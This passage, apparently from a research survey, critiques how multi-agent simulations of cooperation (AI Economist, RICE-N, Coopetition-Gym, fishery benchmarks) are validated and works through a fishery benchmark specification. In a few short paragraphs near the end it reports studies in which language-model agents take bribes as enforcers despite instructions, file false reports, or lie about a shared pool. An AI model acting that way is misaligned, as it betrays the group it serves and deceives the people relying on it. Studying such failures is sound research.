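| A fine can stop overfishing in principle | Selfish agents that overfish without the fine, a confirmed dilemma, and repeated runs under varied assumptions |
| The simulation reproduces how real villages behave | Records from real villages that the modellers did not use to build or tune it, and a better match than a simpler model gives |
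| A fine of this size would reduce catches in a particular village | A forecast made before the village introduces the fine, and a comparison with similar villages that don't |

*Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) provides a good example of the first kind of claim. Agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous, but the poison acted so slowly that they couldn't tell which berry had harmed them. They learned to avoid it once the environment marked any agent that ate it and rewarded others for punishing marked agents. A taboo on a harmless berry also helped, because it gave the agents more practice at punishing and complying. So a pointless rule can benefit a group. That claim doesn't depend on whether any actual taboo arose this way, and the experiment gives no reason to think one did.

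A model that matches past data may still be wrong about the effect of a new policy. Suppose a village's catches fell by 20% after it introduced a fine. One model might attribute the fall to fishers weighing the fine against the extra catch, and another to the shame of being fined in public. Both can match the 20% fall, but if the village doubles the fine, the first model predicts a further fall and the second predicts almost none. We can't tell from the village's past data which model is right, because the village has tried only one size of fine.

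### Taxes in the AI Economist

The AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce introduced in 2020, is a simulated economy for testing tax policy. Dizaji (2024) explains its rules in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*. Between two and ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and earn income from building houses, with the amount depending on their building skill. Another agent, the planner, learns to set taxes that make the economy more productive or more equal. The other agents keep learning too, so they can change how much they work or find ways to pay less tax.

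Its developers reported that the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over a standard formula from tax economics. When people played a simplified version, the learned taxes and the formula gave a similar trade-off, although the learned taxes did better on a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players. The 16% gain is therefore good evidence that a planner can learn useful taxes for agents like these, but it is a poor guide to how much people would gain.

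The main problem with calibration, which means setting a model's numbers to match the real world, is how strongly people respond to taxes. A textbook formula for the top tax rate that raises the most revenue shows why this matters:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+a\,e}.$$

Here $a$ describes how high incomes are distributed, and $e$ is the percentage by which reported income falls when the share that people keep after tax falls by 1%. With $a=1.5$, the best rate is 73% if $e=0.25$ but 57% if $e=0.5$. In the AI Economist, how much agents' income responds to taxes depends on how the designers weighed coins against effort in the agents' rewards. Even a planner that learned perfectly would recommend the wrong rate if that weighting were wrong.

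Dizaji's own experiment shows that the choice of simulator can matter as well. Dizaji added voting to the AI Economist, built a similar world for language-model agents in Concordia, and compared three systems of government. The learning agents built houses most often, relative to trading, under the mixed system, in which agents vote and the government carries out the result. Among the language-model agents, the most collectivist system seemed to encourage building when the game master favored equality, and the most libertarian one when it favored productivity. The first results are ratios and the second are amounts, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But neither is a sound basis for a real constitution, and Dizaji presents the work as exploratory.

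### Climate negotiation in RICE-N

RICE-N is based on more real data. It adds negotiation to RICE, the economist William Nordhaus's regional model of the climate and the economy. Its 27 simulated regions decide how much to invest, trade and cut emissions. Cutting emissions is a public goods dilemma because cuts are expensive for the region that makes them, while every region shares the benefit of a cooler climate.

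RICE-N tests binding agreements as an incentive to cooperate. In the basic two-party version, one region proposes how much each side should cut emissions. If the other accepts, the simulator prevents both from cutting less than they agreed. This is the free, perfect enforcement discussed earlier, and it is a bigger assumption for sovereign states than for agents in a grid world. High cooperation in RICE-N shows what states could gain from an agreement they were certain to keep, but not that they would keep one.

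Modellers can calibrate a climate simulation closely to today's populations, output and emissions, but the case for cutting emissions depends mostly on how much damage warming will do and how much weight future losses should get. Economists have long disputed both. A loss of 100 in a century's time counts as 23 today at a discount rate of 1.5% a year, but as only 1.2 at 4.5%. Two simulations that use these rates can start from the same present-day data, yet agents in one will give that loss about 18 times as much weight as agents in the other. A study should therefore show whether its preferred negotiation rule still performs best across the plausible range of damage estimates and discount rates.

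### Rankings in Coopetition-Gym

Coopetition-Gym, which Pant and Yu released in May 2026, models companies that work together and compete at the same time. Its twenty environments have two to six agents and last 40 to 200 steps. At each step, an agent chooses a single number for how much it contributes to the relationship. The environments fall into four groups, on interdependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity.

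Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms with seven random seeds under three reward settings. If $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s own payoff, the settings are:

- private, where the agent receives $\pi_i$
- integrated, where it receives $\pi_i+\sum_{j\neq i}D_{ij}\pi_j$, plus terms for trust, loyalty or reciprocity in some games
- cooperative, where every agent receives the average payoff.

The coefficient $D_{ij}$ is meant to capture how much agent $i$ depends on agent $j$. For Sony's dependence on Samsung in their joint venture to make LCD panels, the modellers gave Sony's need for panels a weight of 0.5 and its need for production expertise a weight of 0.4. They rated Samsung's importance as a supplier at 1.0 for panels and 0.9 for expertise. This gives $0.5\times1.0+0.4\times0.9=0.86$. Samsung's dependence on Sony is 0.64.

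These numbers measure dependence, but the reward formula uses them as if they measured concern for the partner. A tenant can depend heavily on a landlord without gaining anything when the landlord's profits rise. If the formula is meant to capture the harm to an agent when a partner in financial trouble can't deliver, a simulation could include that effect directly by making the partner's deliveries fail. Adding the partner's profit to the agent's reward instead works like reward exchange and weakens the conflict of interest before training begins, so only the private setting is suitable for testing whether an incentive works on selfish agents.

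The reward setting also changed which algorithms did best. In some algorithms each agent learns independently, while others use information about all the agents during training. In eleven of the twenty environments, the kind that did best changed when the reward went from private to integrated. In the App Store environment, the best independent algorithm was 8.1% ahead under private reward, but 1.7% behind under integrated reward and 3.5% behind under cooperative reward.

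Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. This table compares the best algorithm of each kind under integrated reward. Positive numbers mean independent learning did better.

| Group of environments | Lead of independent learning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | 7.7% | 2.8% to 13.1% |
| Collective action | 11.8% | 6.6% to 19.4% |
| Reciprocity | −2.9% | −6.8% to 1.5% |

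The interval for the last group, which includes the App Store, contains zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Pant and Yu describe the pattern differently, saying that central training has the advantage in collective action, so anyone citing the result should use the measured figures.

Another of their findings may be weak evidence about learning. They report that the $D_{ij}$ terms accounted for a median of 60% of returns in the collective action games, and that this share grew with the number of agents $n$ roughly as $1-1/n$. Adding other agents' payoffs to the score would produce that pattern even if behavior did not change. If $n$ agents earn $\pi$ each under both rewards and $D_{ij}=1$, the integrated return is $n\pi$ and the private return is $\pi$, so the share is $(n\pi-\pi)/n\pi=1-1/n$. A fair comparison would train agents under each setting and then score them all on their private payoffs.

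### How the four business cases got their scores

Four of the environments represent real business relationships. Analysts scored each simulation out of 60 against the historical record, and Pant and Yu present the scores as evidence that the models capture what happened. The models come from four reports, all titled *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, on interdependence (2025), trust (2025), collective action (2026) and reciprocity (2026).

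| Case | Score in Coopetition-Gym | Score in the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and Sony's LCD venture | 59 of 60 (98.3%) | 58 of 60 (96.7%) |
| Renault–Nissan alliance | 49 of 60 (81.7%) | 49 of 60 (81.7%) |
| Apache web server project | 52 of 60 (86.7%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Apple's App Store | 48 of 55 (87.3%) | 43 of 51 (84.3%) |

Pant and Yu attribute the extra Samsung–Sony point to a refinement during peer review. The Apache scores differ by eight points, so either the model or the scoring must have changed a good deal between the two versions. It is also not entirely clear which model each score describes. Coopetition-Gym lists the Samsung–Sony environment among its trust games and the Renault–Nissan one among its interdependence games, but the Samsung–Sony score belongs to an interdependence model and the Renault–Nissan score to a trust model.

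A bigger problem is that the modellers tested their simulations against the same history they had used to build them. In the Samsung–Sony case, the record suggested that cooperation raised the partners' investment by 15% to 50%. The first version of the model produced a rise of 166% and scored 46. The modellers then tried a different formula for how investment creates value, with several settings, and found one that produced a rise of 41% and scored 58. The interdependence report supports this choice with more than 22,000 simulated trials and a very small p-value. Those trials show that the two formulas reliably give different results, but they add no historical evidence beyond the one joint venture.

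For Renault and Nissan, the modellers set the level of cooperation in each period themselves. They put it above normal until 2018, far below normal during the crisis that followed the arrest of the alliance's leader, Carlos Ghosn, and moderately above normal afterwards. Simulated trust fell from 1.0 to 0.15 in the crisis and had recovered only to 0.45 by the end. This incomplete recovery is not an independent finding, because the trust report justifies its fast rate of trust loss by the 2018 collapse and its slow rate of healing by the fact that people still talked about the crisis in 2025.

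The Apache model also used information from the events it explained. For the rewrite that led to version 2.0, the modellers raised the core developers' loyalty from 0.82 to 0.85 and cut outside contributors' loyalty from 0.45 to 0.35. The model then gave a core developer 6.4 times the effort of an outside contributor, close to the recorded ratio of about six.

The App Store report is the most informative because it includes all its marks. In its 66-quarter simulation, the modellers lowered the developers' cooperation when complaints about Apple's commission grew, lowered it again when Epic Games sued, and raised Apple's when it cut its commission for small developers. They then gave the model five out of five for getting the timing of these phases right. Without that criterion, the score would be 38 of 46, or 82.6%, just below the report's pass mark of 83%.

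The model did worst on the size of the response, scoring zero for both the period of growing tension and the crisis. It underestimated how far cooperation fell. This row of the table is the most useful one for anyone who wants to know what happens when a platform angers its developers.

### Would a fitted model predict a new case?

Fitting a known history is a useful first check, since a model that can't reproduce the past even when adjusted to fit it is unlikely to predict the future. But these four scores come from models with a lot of freedom to fit the history. The App Store model uses 13 listed parameters and the hand-placed shocks to describe five phases of one relationship. Its instructions for users include adjusting the parameters until the output matches what they have observed, which nearly guarantees a match.

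The reciprocity report acknowledges that its fit doesn't validate the mechanism, because developers may have responded to Apple for other reasons. Pant and Yu likewise describe the four cases as existence proofs, not predictions of future events. Their scores therefore support a version of the first claim, that these equations can produce a history like the real one, but they only weakly support the second claim and don't support the third.

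The reports' "what if" experiments show how easily a simulation's assumptions can be mistaken for findings. In one, Apple cuts its commission in 2019, and average cooperation is 12% to 18% higher. To represent the early cut, the modellers reduced the shock of the crisis from −0.40 to −0.10 and the earlier shock from −0.15 to −0.05, and added 0.15 to Apple's cooperation. The higher cooperation therefore reflects their assumption that the cut would prevent most of the conflict.

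The Samsung–Sony model also predicts that Sony would have invested about 25.3 units instead of 22.9 if it had found a second supplier. This prediction follows more directly from the model's structure, because the modellers changed only Sony's dependence and the bargaining power that came with it, but there are no observations to test it against.

A better test would hide part of the history from the simulation. Modellers could set every parameter from the App Store's first ten years, then give the simulation the date of Epic's lawsuit but not the developers' reaction, and see how large a reaction it predicts. They would supply the date because no model of cooperation could be expected to forecast the lawsuit. They should compare the simulation's forecast with a very simple one, such as that cooperation next quarter will equal cooperation this quarter. With more cases, they could use some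 relationships to settle the rules for choosing parameters, then apply those rules unchanged to the others. People who don't know the model's output should choose the parameters.

### What people do in commons experiments

Laboratory experiments with people make the second claim easier to test, because researchers can run many groups under the same rules and change one rule at a time. The reputation study described earlier did this by having people and agents play the same game. Experiments on shared resources provide further tests, and learning agents fail some of them.

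In an influential set of these experiments, which Janssen and colleagues published in 2010, groups harvested tokens that grew back on a shared map. People cooperated much more when they could talk, even though nobody could enforce a promise. According to Dizaji, punishment that was costly to the punisher helped only when people could also communicate.

Hertz and colleagues, who include Janssen, point out that no model based on multi-agent reinforcement learning yet explains why people overuse a shared resource less when they can talk. Talking may help them coordinate, build trust or put pressure on each other. The tone of the conversation seems to matter more than its content. The language-model agents in GovSim also overused their resource less when they could talk, but that isn't enough to show that the cause is the same.

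People and learning agents can also reach similar arrangements in different ways. When people could talk but not punish, they divided the map into equal areas. In the common-pool experiments by Perolat and colleagues, agents created territories by driving others off with their beams, and inequality rose. If a study measured only whether territories appeared, the model would seem to have succeeded, but someone planning a fishery would also want to know whether the territories were agreed on or taken by force.

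Agents and people also differ in how much they cooperate without an incentive, which affects any estimate of how well the incentive works. Purely selfish agents usually fail to cooperate in social dilemmas, while many people cooperate to some degree anyway. Suppose a contract gets both people and agents to cooperate 90% of the time. If the agents started at 10% and the people at 60%, the contract raised cooperation by 80 points among agents but only 30 among people. Researchers often respond by adding guilt or altruism to the agents until they behave more like people. That is reasonable for the second claim, but the data used to adjust the agents can't also serve as the test.

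Hertz and colleagues distinguish models that reproduce the general pattern of human behaviour from models that learn to copy human players in detail. Copying has had some success in prediction. In one study, researchers used such copies to design psychological tasks to be harder, and people did find them harder. A copy may still fail when a policy changes the game, because it was trained only on how people act under the old rules. Testing it on a rule missing from its training data would show how far it can be trusted.

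### Starting points and tipping points

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that the field should combine learning agents with complex-systems science, which studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Complex-systems models are simple enough to analyse fully, but their agents often just copy whoever is doing well. Reinforcement learning agents learn for themselves in changing environments, but the simulations are slow, noisy and hard to interpret.

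Their proposal is to replace the noisy learning process with an equation for its average effect. Let $x_i(s,a)$ be the probability that agent $i$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$. After each learning step, it becomes

$$x_i'(s,a)=\frac{x_i(s,a)\,e^{\alpha_i\delta_i(s,a)}}{Z_i(s)},$$

where $\delta_i(s,a)$ is how much better the action turned out than expected, averaged over chance and over what the others do. The learning rate is $\alpha_i$, and $Z_i(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions that do better than expected become more likely. A computer can follow this equation from hundreds of starting points in little time.

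The demonstration uses two agents who share an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, the agents play an ordinary public goods game. Each agent that defects adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at that step. After a collapse, both receive −5 per step until the environment recovers, which takes 100 steps on average.

The agents always learned to defect when the discount factor was below 0.7 and always learned to cooperate when it was above 0.85. Between these values, the outcome depended on how cooperative they were at the start. The average level of cooperation rose smoothly across this range, even though each pair ended up either cooperating fully or defecting fully.

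Whether the agents cooperated also depended on the group's history, an effect complex-systems researchers call hysteresis. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor during learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When the researchers lowered it again, the agents kept cooperating until it reached about 0.7.

A community that already cooperates may keep cooperating under conditions that would never have led it to start. A benchmark that always begins with untrained agents can't detect this. If the people in the real case distrust each other, the agents should start out defecting, as they did when Willis and colleagues introduced reward sharing only after selfish training. It would also be worth testing whether agents keep cooperating after the incentive is removed, since a temporary subsidy is much cheaper than a permanent one.

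Tipping points also make small studies misleading. If 70% of starting points lead to cooperation, all five runs in a five-run study will end in cooperation 17% of the time, and the method will look completely reliable. Stopping runs too early can also mislead. In the example, two pairs of agents seemed to have settled after about 180 learning steps and barely changed for another 200, then moved to opposite outcomes.

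Barfuss and colleagues cite work showing that the randomness the equation averages away can help agents learn to cooperate, so its thresholds may be wrong for ordinary learning agents. They expect similar tipping points in large simulations, but nobody has yet established systematically when these occur. The small model is most useful for suggesting what to test, such as a range of discount factors in Clean Up.

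### The case for models that claim no realism

The two-state game is useful partly because it doesn't represent any particular lake or forest. It has few parameters, so tuning it to give a desired answer would be hard to hide, and readers can rerun it across the full range of each one. It can also disprove general claims. For example, it shows that selfish agents don't always need reciprocity to protect a shared resource, because concern for the future is sometimes enough.

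Abstract games also let researchers check results against a calculation. Coopetition-Gym includes computed reference policies, and in all five collective action games one learning algorithm did 0.6% to 1.3% better than a reference labelled as an upper bound. The reference covered only agents that contribute the same amount at every step, but the algorithm had learned to vary its contributions. In a detailed simulation of a company, nobody would have known the best fixed contribution, so the advantage of varying it would have been much harder to spot.

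The strongest objection is that abstract games may leave out what makes cooperation work. Hertz and colleagues note that the rules in long-lasting fisheries mostly govern where, when and how people fish, and rarely how much. A game in which agents only choose a catch can't represent a closed season or a ban on certain nets. This objection justifies adding space and seasons to the game, but it justifies adding a real fishery's name, fleet size and fish prices only if the study also has data on how that fishery's crews respond to rule changes.

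Realistic details can make a weak result too persuasive. A score of 98.3% for Samsung and Sony sounds like a measurement of two companies, but readers would question the assumptions if the same equations described players called A and B. Players called A and B are enough for a first test of an incentive. If the incentive works, researchers can add one feature measured in the real case, such as the share of violations that inspectors detect, and test whether it still works.

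## Writing a benchmark specification, with a worked fishery example

A benchmark specification lists the features a benchmark must have and, for each one, gives a test that an outsider can run. GovSim's fishery is simple enough to specify by hand. The lake holds 100 tons of fish, and the amount the boats leave doubles after each of the 12 rounds, up to 100 tons.

### When overfishing pays

If $n$ boats share half the stock equally, each catches $50/n$ tons a round and the lake refills. Suppose one boat doubles its catch once, and everyone then goes back to taking half the stock. The boat gains $50/n$ immediately, but the lake is $100/n$ tons short in the next round. It stays short, because taking half and doubling the rest keeps the stock where it is. Every boat therefore loses $50/n^2$ in each later round. With $k$ rounds still to come, overfishing pays if

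$$\frac{50}{n}>k\,\frac{50}{n^2},\qquad\text{that is, if } k<n.$$

The group gains $50/n$ once and loses $50/n$ in every later round, so it is worse off whenever at least two rounds remain.

| Boats | Boat's gain from overfishing in round 1 | Boat's loss over the next 11 rounds | Rounds in which overfishing pays the boat but hurts the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 22 | 8 to 10 |
| 12 | 4.17 | 3.82 | 1 to 10 |
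| 20 | 2.5 | 1.375 | 1 to 10 |

With 20 boats the dilemma exists from the start, but a study with five could test an incentive for seven rounds in which it isn't needed.

That conclusion depends on how the other boats respond. Suppose all five boats rebuild the stock immediately by catching 6 tons each in the next round instead of 10. The boat that overfished then gains 10 tons and loses only 4, so it comes out ahead even if it overfishes in round 1. The specification should state which response the designers assumed, and both are worth testing.

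Selfish agents may also empty the lake when they would gain nothing by overfishing if the others held back. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) trained selfish learners on this fishery with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives the future the weight of nine undiscounted rounds. If five agents together took half the stock, none would have a reason to overfish. Yet the five learners emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each, compared with 120 each under equal sharing. An agent that holds back while the others empty the lake gets less. The five-boat game therefore has fear, while the 20-boat game has both fear and greed.

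### What every test of an incentive method needs

These six features are essential whatever the study claims.

| Feature | Test that it is present | Cost of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interests | Raise one boat's catch in the records; no other boat's training reward should change | Almost none |
| A real dilemma | Draw a Schelling diagram, then train a new selfish boat against restrained ones | 630 short episodes for 20 boats, plus a few training runs |
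| Known reference outcomes | Calculate the best group result and the selfish result from the same rules | Little in a small game; extra training in a grid world |
| A control without the dilemma | Remove the later harm from overfishing; the method should stop helping | One more condition for every method |
| Complete accounts | Catches, payments, fees and fines should add up to the fish that left the lake | Some extra logging |
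| An equal chance to learn | Give every method the same information, training steps and number of tuning trials | Tuning can cost more than the final runs |

The best plan for the fishery is to take 50 tons in each of the first 11 rounds and all 100 in the last, since fish left after round 12 are worth nothing to the boats. That makes 650 tons, or 130 for each of the five boats, 10 more than GovSim's figure for perfect management. If the boats empty the lake in round 1, the total is 100 tons.

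A simple control is a lake that refills to 100 tons however much the boats leave. Taking more than half then does no later harm, so a fine that still reduces catches only discourages fishing. A second control is a lake with no regrowth, where the boats can only divide the first 100 tons. Downes and colleagues recommend zero-sum games as a diagnostic because the agents' interests conflict directly. In the fishery, a total catch above 100 tons would also reveal an accounting error, since no incentive could raise it that high.

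*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used both reference outcomes and a control. Four copies of a language model drew on a shared energy reserve that replenished itself. All three model families preserved the reserve when it could replace what they needed, and ran it down when demand was higher. The researchers then calculated what a central planner and self-interested users would each do under the same rules. At a discount factor of 0.95, both would have preserved the reserve. The models' failure is therefore weak evidence of a conflict between individual and group interests. They behaved like users who cared too little about later rounds, and an incentive that helped them might work only by making them plan ahead.

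Reference policies can be very simple. Pant and Yu include 101 policies that each contribute a fixed amount at every step, and a fishery benchmark could include policies that always catch a fixed amount. Their reference study cost $10,500 in computing, or about $1.56 for each of its 6,720 combinations of algorithm, environment, reward setting and random seed.

The last row of the table matters because it can greatly change a baseline's results. Bharadwaj and colleagues' common-reward agents caught 2 tons each over the year when they explored by acting at random half the time, and 113 tons each when they did so a tenth of the time. In the first case, five agents' random choices alone would add up to requests for about 53 tons a month from a full lake, more than it can replace. The agents probably learned to ask for almost nothing to make up for each other's exploration. A study that tried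 only the first setting would have compared its method with a very weak baseline.

### What depends on the claim

A study that claims only that an incentive can work in principle may stop at those six features. Other claims need more.

| Claim | Feature to add | Test that it is present | Cost of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works without a free, perfect enforcer | Paid inspectors who make mistakes | Stop paying them; inspections should fall | New roles, and more training |
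| It works for parties in different positions | Unequal boats | Swap the positions; returns should follow the position | Results for every role |
| It works in a group that outsiders can join | Newcomers and unfamiliar partners | Compare a newcomer with one more trained member | Building and checking the partners |
| It survives disruption | A bad season | Rerun from the same starting point without it | Twice as many test episodes |
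| It works through reputation | Records that last between episodes | Shuffle the names; behaviour should change | Longer training |
| Agents can govern themselves | Rules they can propose and change | Ignore the votes; outcomes should change | Many more possible actions |
| It predicts a real case | Data from that case | Forecast results that the modellers haven't seen | Often years of waiting |

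When agents vote, the specification also has to state what they see on the ballot. In Rehm's fishery, a law that removed a member passed 8% of the time when the preview named that member, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed nobody. Two studies of the same voting rule could reach opposite conclusions if their ballots showed different information.

### A fine and its inspectors

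In the 20-boat fishery, the incentive method is a fine. Overfishing in round 1 gives a boat a net gain of $2.5-1.375=1.125$ tons. If inspectors check a random quarter of the boats and make no mistakes, a fine $F$ deters overfishing when $0.25F>1.125$, or $F>4.5$ tons.

That is enough only at the start. By round 10, a boat that overfishes has only two rounds left in which to lose anything, so the fine must exceed 9 tons. It must also exceed 9 tons in round 1 if the other boats rebuild the stock immediately. A boat that takes far more than double its share gains even more, so the fine should grow with the excess catch.

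A boat that doubles its catch in round 1 has only 5 tons, so it can't pay a fine of 9 tons. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) limits each fine to what the member holds. In a fishery with that rule, early fines are weaker than the specified settings, unless boats can owe the rest.

Now suppose each inspection costs half a ton. Checking five boats in each of the first ten rounds costs 25 tons, which is also what the group loses if one boat overfishes in round 1 and nobody rebuilds the stock. The inspections are well worth this cost if they stop the boats from emptying the lake. But they are open to the second-order free riding described earlier, because each boat's share of the cost is only an eighth of a ton per round and a boat that stops paying hardly changes its own chance of inspection.

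The balance of the inspection fund shows whether enforcement can pay for itself. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) proposes this measure for public goods games. In that model, the fund could cover its costs only after the members who contributed to the public good but not to the fund had died out. If a benchmark refills the fund from outside, the balance no longer shows when enforcement fails to cover its costs.

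Raising the fine may not help if the inspectors choose how often to work. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes an irrigation game by Weissing and Ostrom in which one farmer may steal water while another, waiting for a turn, decides whether to watch. In equilibrium, a higher penalty leads to less watching. In the fishery, a boat is indifferent to overfishing in round 1 if the fine is 4.5 tons and inspectors check 25% of boats, or if the fine is 9 tons and they check 12.5%. The inspectors could respond to the higher fine by checking half as many boats, and overfishing would not fall. A study therefore needs to record the inspection rate as well as the number of fines.

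Inspectors may also take bribes. Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games in which five language-model agents contributed to a common pot for 15 rounds, and one of them, the leader, could fine the rest. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna gave smaller fines to free riders who offered them payments, even when instructed to put the group's earnings first. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents rarely offered bribes, but their leaders set fines so badly that they wasted part of the gains from cooperation. Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines had mixed effects, and it lowered group earnings when one persistent free rider offered the leader a minimal bribe.

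In the fishery, the fine per excess ton should be the same for boats that paid an inspector and boats that didn't. If it is lower for boats that paid, the inspectors are selling exemptions. If the fines are the same but the total catch, after subtracting fees and lost fines, is no higher than without inspectors, enforcement isn't worth its cost.

### Unequal boats

If one boat has 24% of the legal catch and the other nineteen have 4% each, the large boat has the stronger reason to protect the lake early on. An extra ton caught in round 1 reduces the large boat's later catch by 2.64 tons, but a small boat's by only 0.44 tons.

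Near the end, the large boat is harder to deter. If it doubles its catch in round 10, it gains 12 tons and loses 5.76, for a net gain of 6.24. A small boat that does the same gains 2 tons and loses 0.16, for a net gain of 1.84. With a quarter of boats inspected, a 10-ton fine takes an average of 2.5 tons from an overfishing boat, which is enough to deter a small boat but far too little to deter the large one. The overall rate of overfishing would look low because 19 boats in 20 comply, so the study has to report excess catch separately for each size of boat.

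*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports its results by role in this way. Four language-model agents share a pool that doubles each round, and one acts last, after seeing what the others took. Averaged over six models, the share of runs in which the pool survived was 53% lower with one agent acting last than in a group of equals. It was 77% lower when the last agent could take everything left, and 87% lower when that agent could also lie about the size of the pool.

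The same experiment shows why designers should check a borrowed score against the agents' rewards. Its efficiency score, adapted from GovSim, rises as agents extract more. But these agents also earn from what stays in the pool, and the group earns most when nobody extracts. Among equals, GPT-4o agents earned more in total than Llama-3.3-70B agents (1,052 against 920) but scored lower on efficiency (0.81 against 1.00).

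### Newcomers

A newcomer can ruin the fishery without breaking a rule. Suppose each of the 20 boats has a fixed quota of 2.5 tons, and a twenty-first boat arrives with the same quota. The fleet now takes 52.5 tons a round. The stock falls from 100 to 95, then 85, 65 and 25, and in the fifth round the boats empty the lake, which researchers who measured only compliance would count as a complete success.

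Tying the quota to the stock and the number of boats avoids this. *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (2018) sets each user's legal share in proportion to the current stock. If 21 boats split half the stock, each quota would be 2.38 tons, and the lake would stay full.

When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to GovSim, the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 34.8, and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 on a 100-point scale. But the newcomer was also unfamiliar with the group's history. A comparison run with a newcomer given ordinary instructions would separate the effect of greed from that of unfamiliarity.

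If boats can report each other, a newcomer can also abuse the enforcement system by filing false reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three settings, including a fishery with 4 to 20 agents, half of them bad actors. Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target. In the fishery, agents filed many false reports when instructed to win aggressively. Agents fine-tuned on unrelated bad advice or insecure code mostly reported real violations, perhaps because they too needed the fish. A better system tracked how reliable each agent had been and increased the penalty for repeated misconduct. Across the settings, the best version removed half as many good agents as the simplest rule and just as many bad ones.

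The key metric for the fishery is the share of fines that fall on boats within their quota. Total catch might not reveal these wrongful fines, because removing an honest boat leaves more fish for the rest.

### A bad season

Suppose the fish left after round 1 grow by only half instead of doubling, and growth then returns to normal. Each ton left in the lake adds 1.5 tons to the next stock instead of 2, so each boat gains less from restraint. The fine needed in round 1 rises from 4.5 tons to about 5.9. A fine of 5 that worked in a normal year would fail in this one, even with the same inspections.

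To detect this, a study can compare overfishing in the bad round with overfishing in the same round of an undisturbed run. It should not score each method only against its own normal performance. A method that keeps the stock at 40 tons in both good and bad years would score 100%, while one whose stock drops from 100 tons to 80 would score 80%, despite leaving twice as many fish. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a common baseline for people and language-model agents in Commons Harvest.

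Severity should vary too. In the middle setting of Rehm's experiments, the lake shrinks until its average yield over the 12 rounds exactly matches what five agents need. Only 5% of groups got through without anyone starving, whether or not they could make laws. Testing only the abundant lake, where laws had seemed to help, would have made self-government look more robust than it was.

### A reporting sheet

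A completed sheet for the 20-boat fishery might look like this. The designers should fill in everything except the results before training starts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A fine can stop selfish boats from overfishing, in principle |
| Agents | 20 boats with separate networks, each trained on its own net catch |
| Rules | 100-ton lake; remaining fish double; 12 rounds; boats know which is the last |
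| Evidence of a dilemma | In round 1, overfishing gains 2.5 and loses 1.375 if the others go on taking half the stock, or 0.25 if they rebuild it |
| Reference outcomes | 100 tons if the boats empty the lake in round 1; 650 under the best plan |
| Controls | A lake that always refills; a lake with no regrowth |
| Incentive | Fine of 10 tons; a quarter of boats inspected; boats can owe fines |
| Costs | 2.5 tons a round for inspectors; who pays them and where the fines go |
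| Training | Steps, tuning trials, exploration rate and number of runs for each method, including the selfish baseline |
| Main results | Total net catch and the worst-off boat's net catch, with every run shown |
| Signs of failure | Overfishing by round and boat size; wrongful fines; inspection rate; fund balance; collapses |
| Additions | Inspectors, unequal boats, newcomers and a bad season, each tested alone and then all together |
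| Not tested | Lasting reputations, rules that boats can change, real crews |

The last row keeps readers from assuming that the fishery covers more than it does.

### Realism and knowing the cause

Each addition makes the fishery more realistic, but it also makes failures harder to explain. Lee and colleagues describe this trade-off for societies of AI agents and recommend turning each property into settings researchers can adjust. *M3-BENCH* similarly adds new sources of social difficulty at each level.

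The fishery has four additions. Suppose each version needs ten runs with the fine and ten without. Testing the plain fishery and each addition alone takes 100 runs, while testing every combination takes 320. The smaller design can miss problems that arise only when additions combine. For example, a large boat can afford a bigger bribe than a small one, so inspectors who stay honest when all boats are the same size may take bribes when one is larger.

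A reasonable compromise is to test each addition alone and then all four together, which takes 120 runs. If the fine works in every version except the one with all four, the researchers can remove one addition at a time from the full fishery, which takes another 80 runs. If the fine works again without the large boat, they should look at what that boat paid the inspectors.
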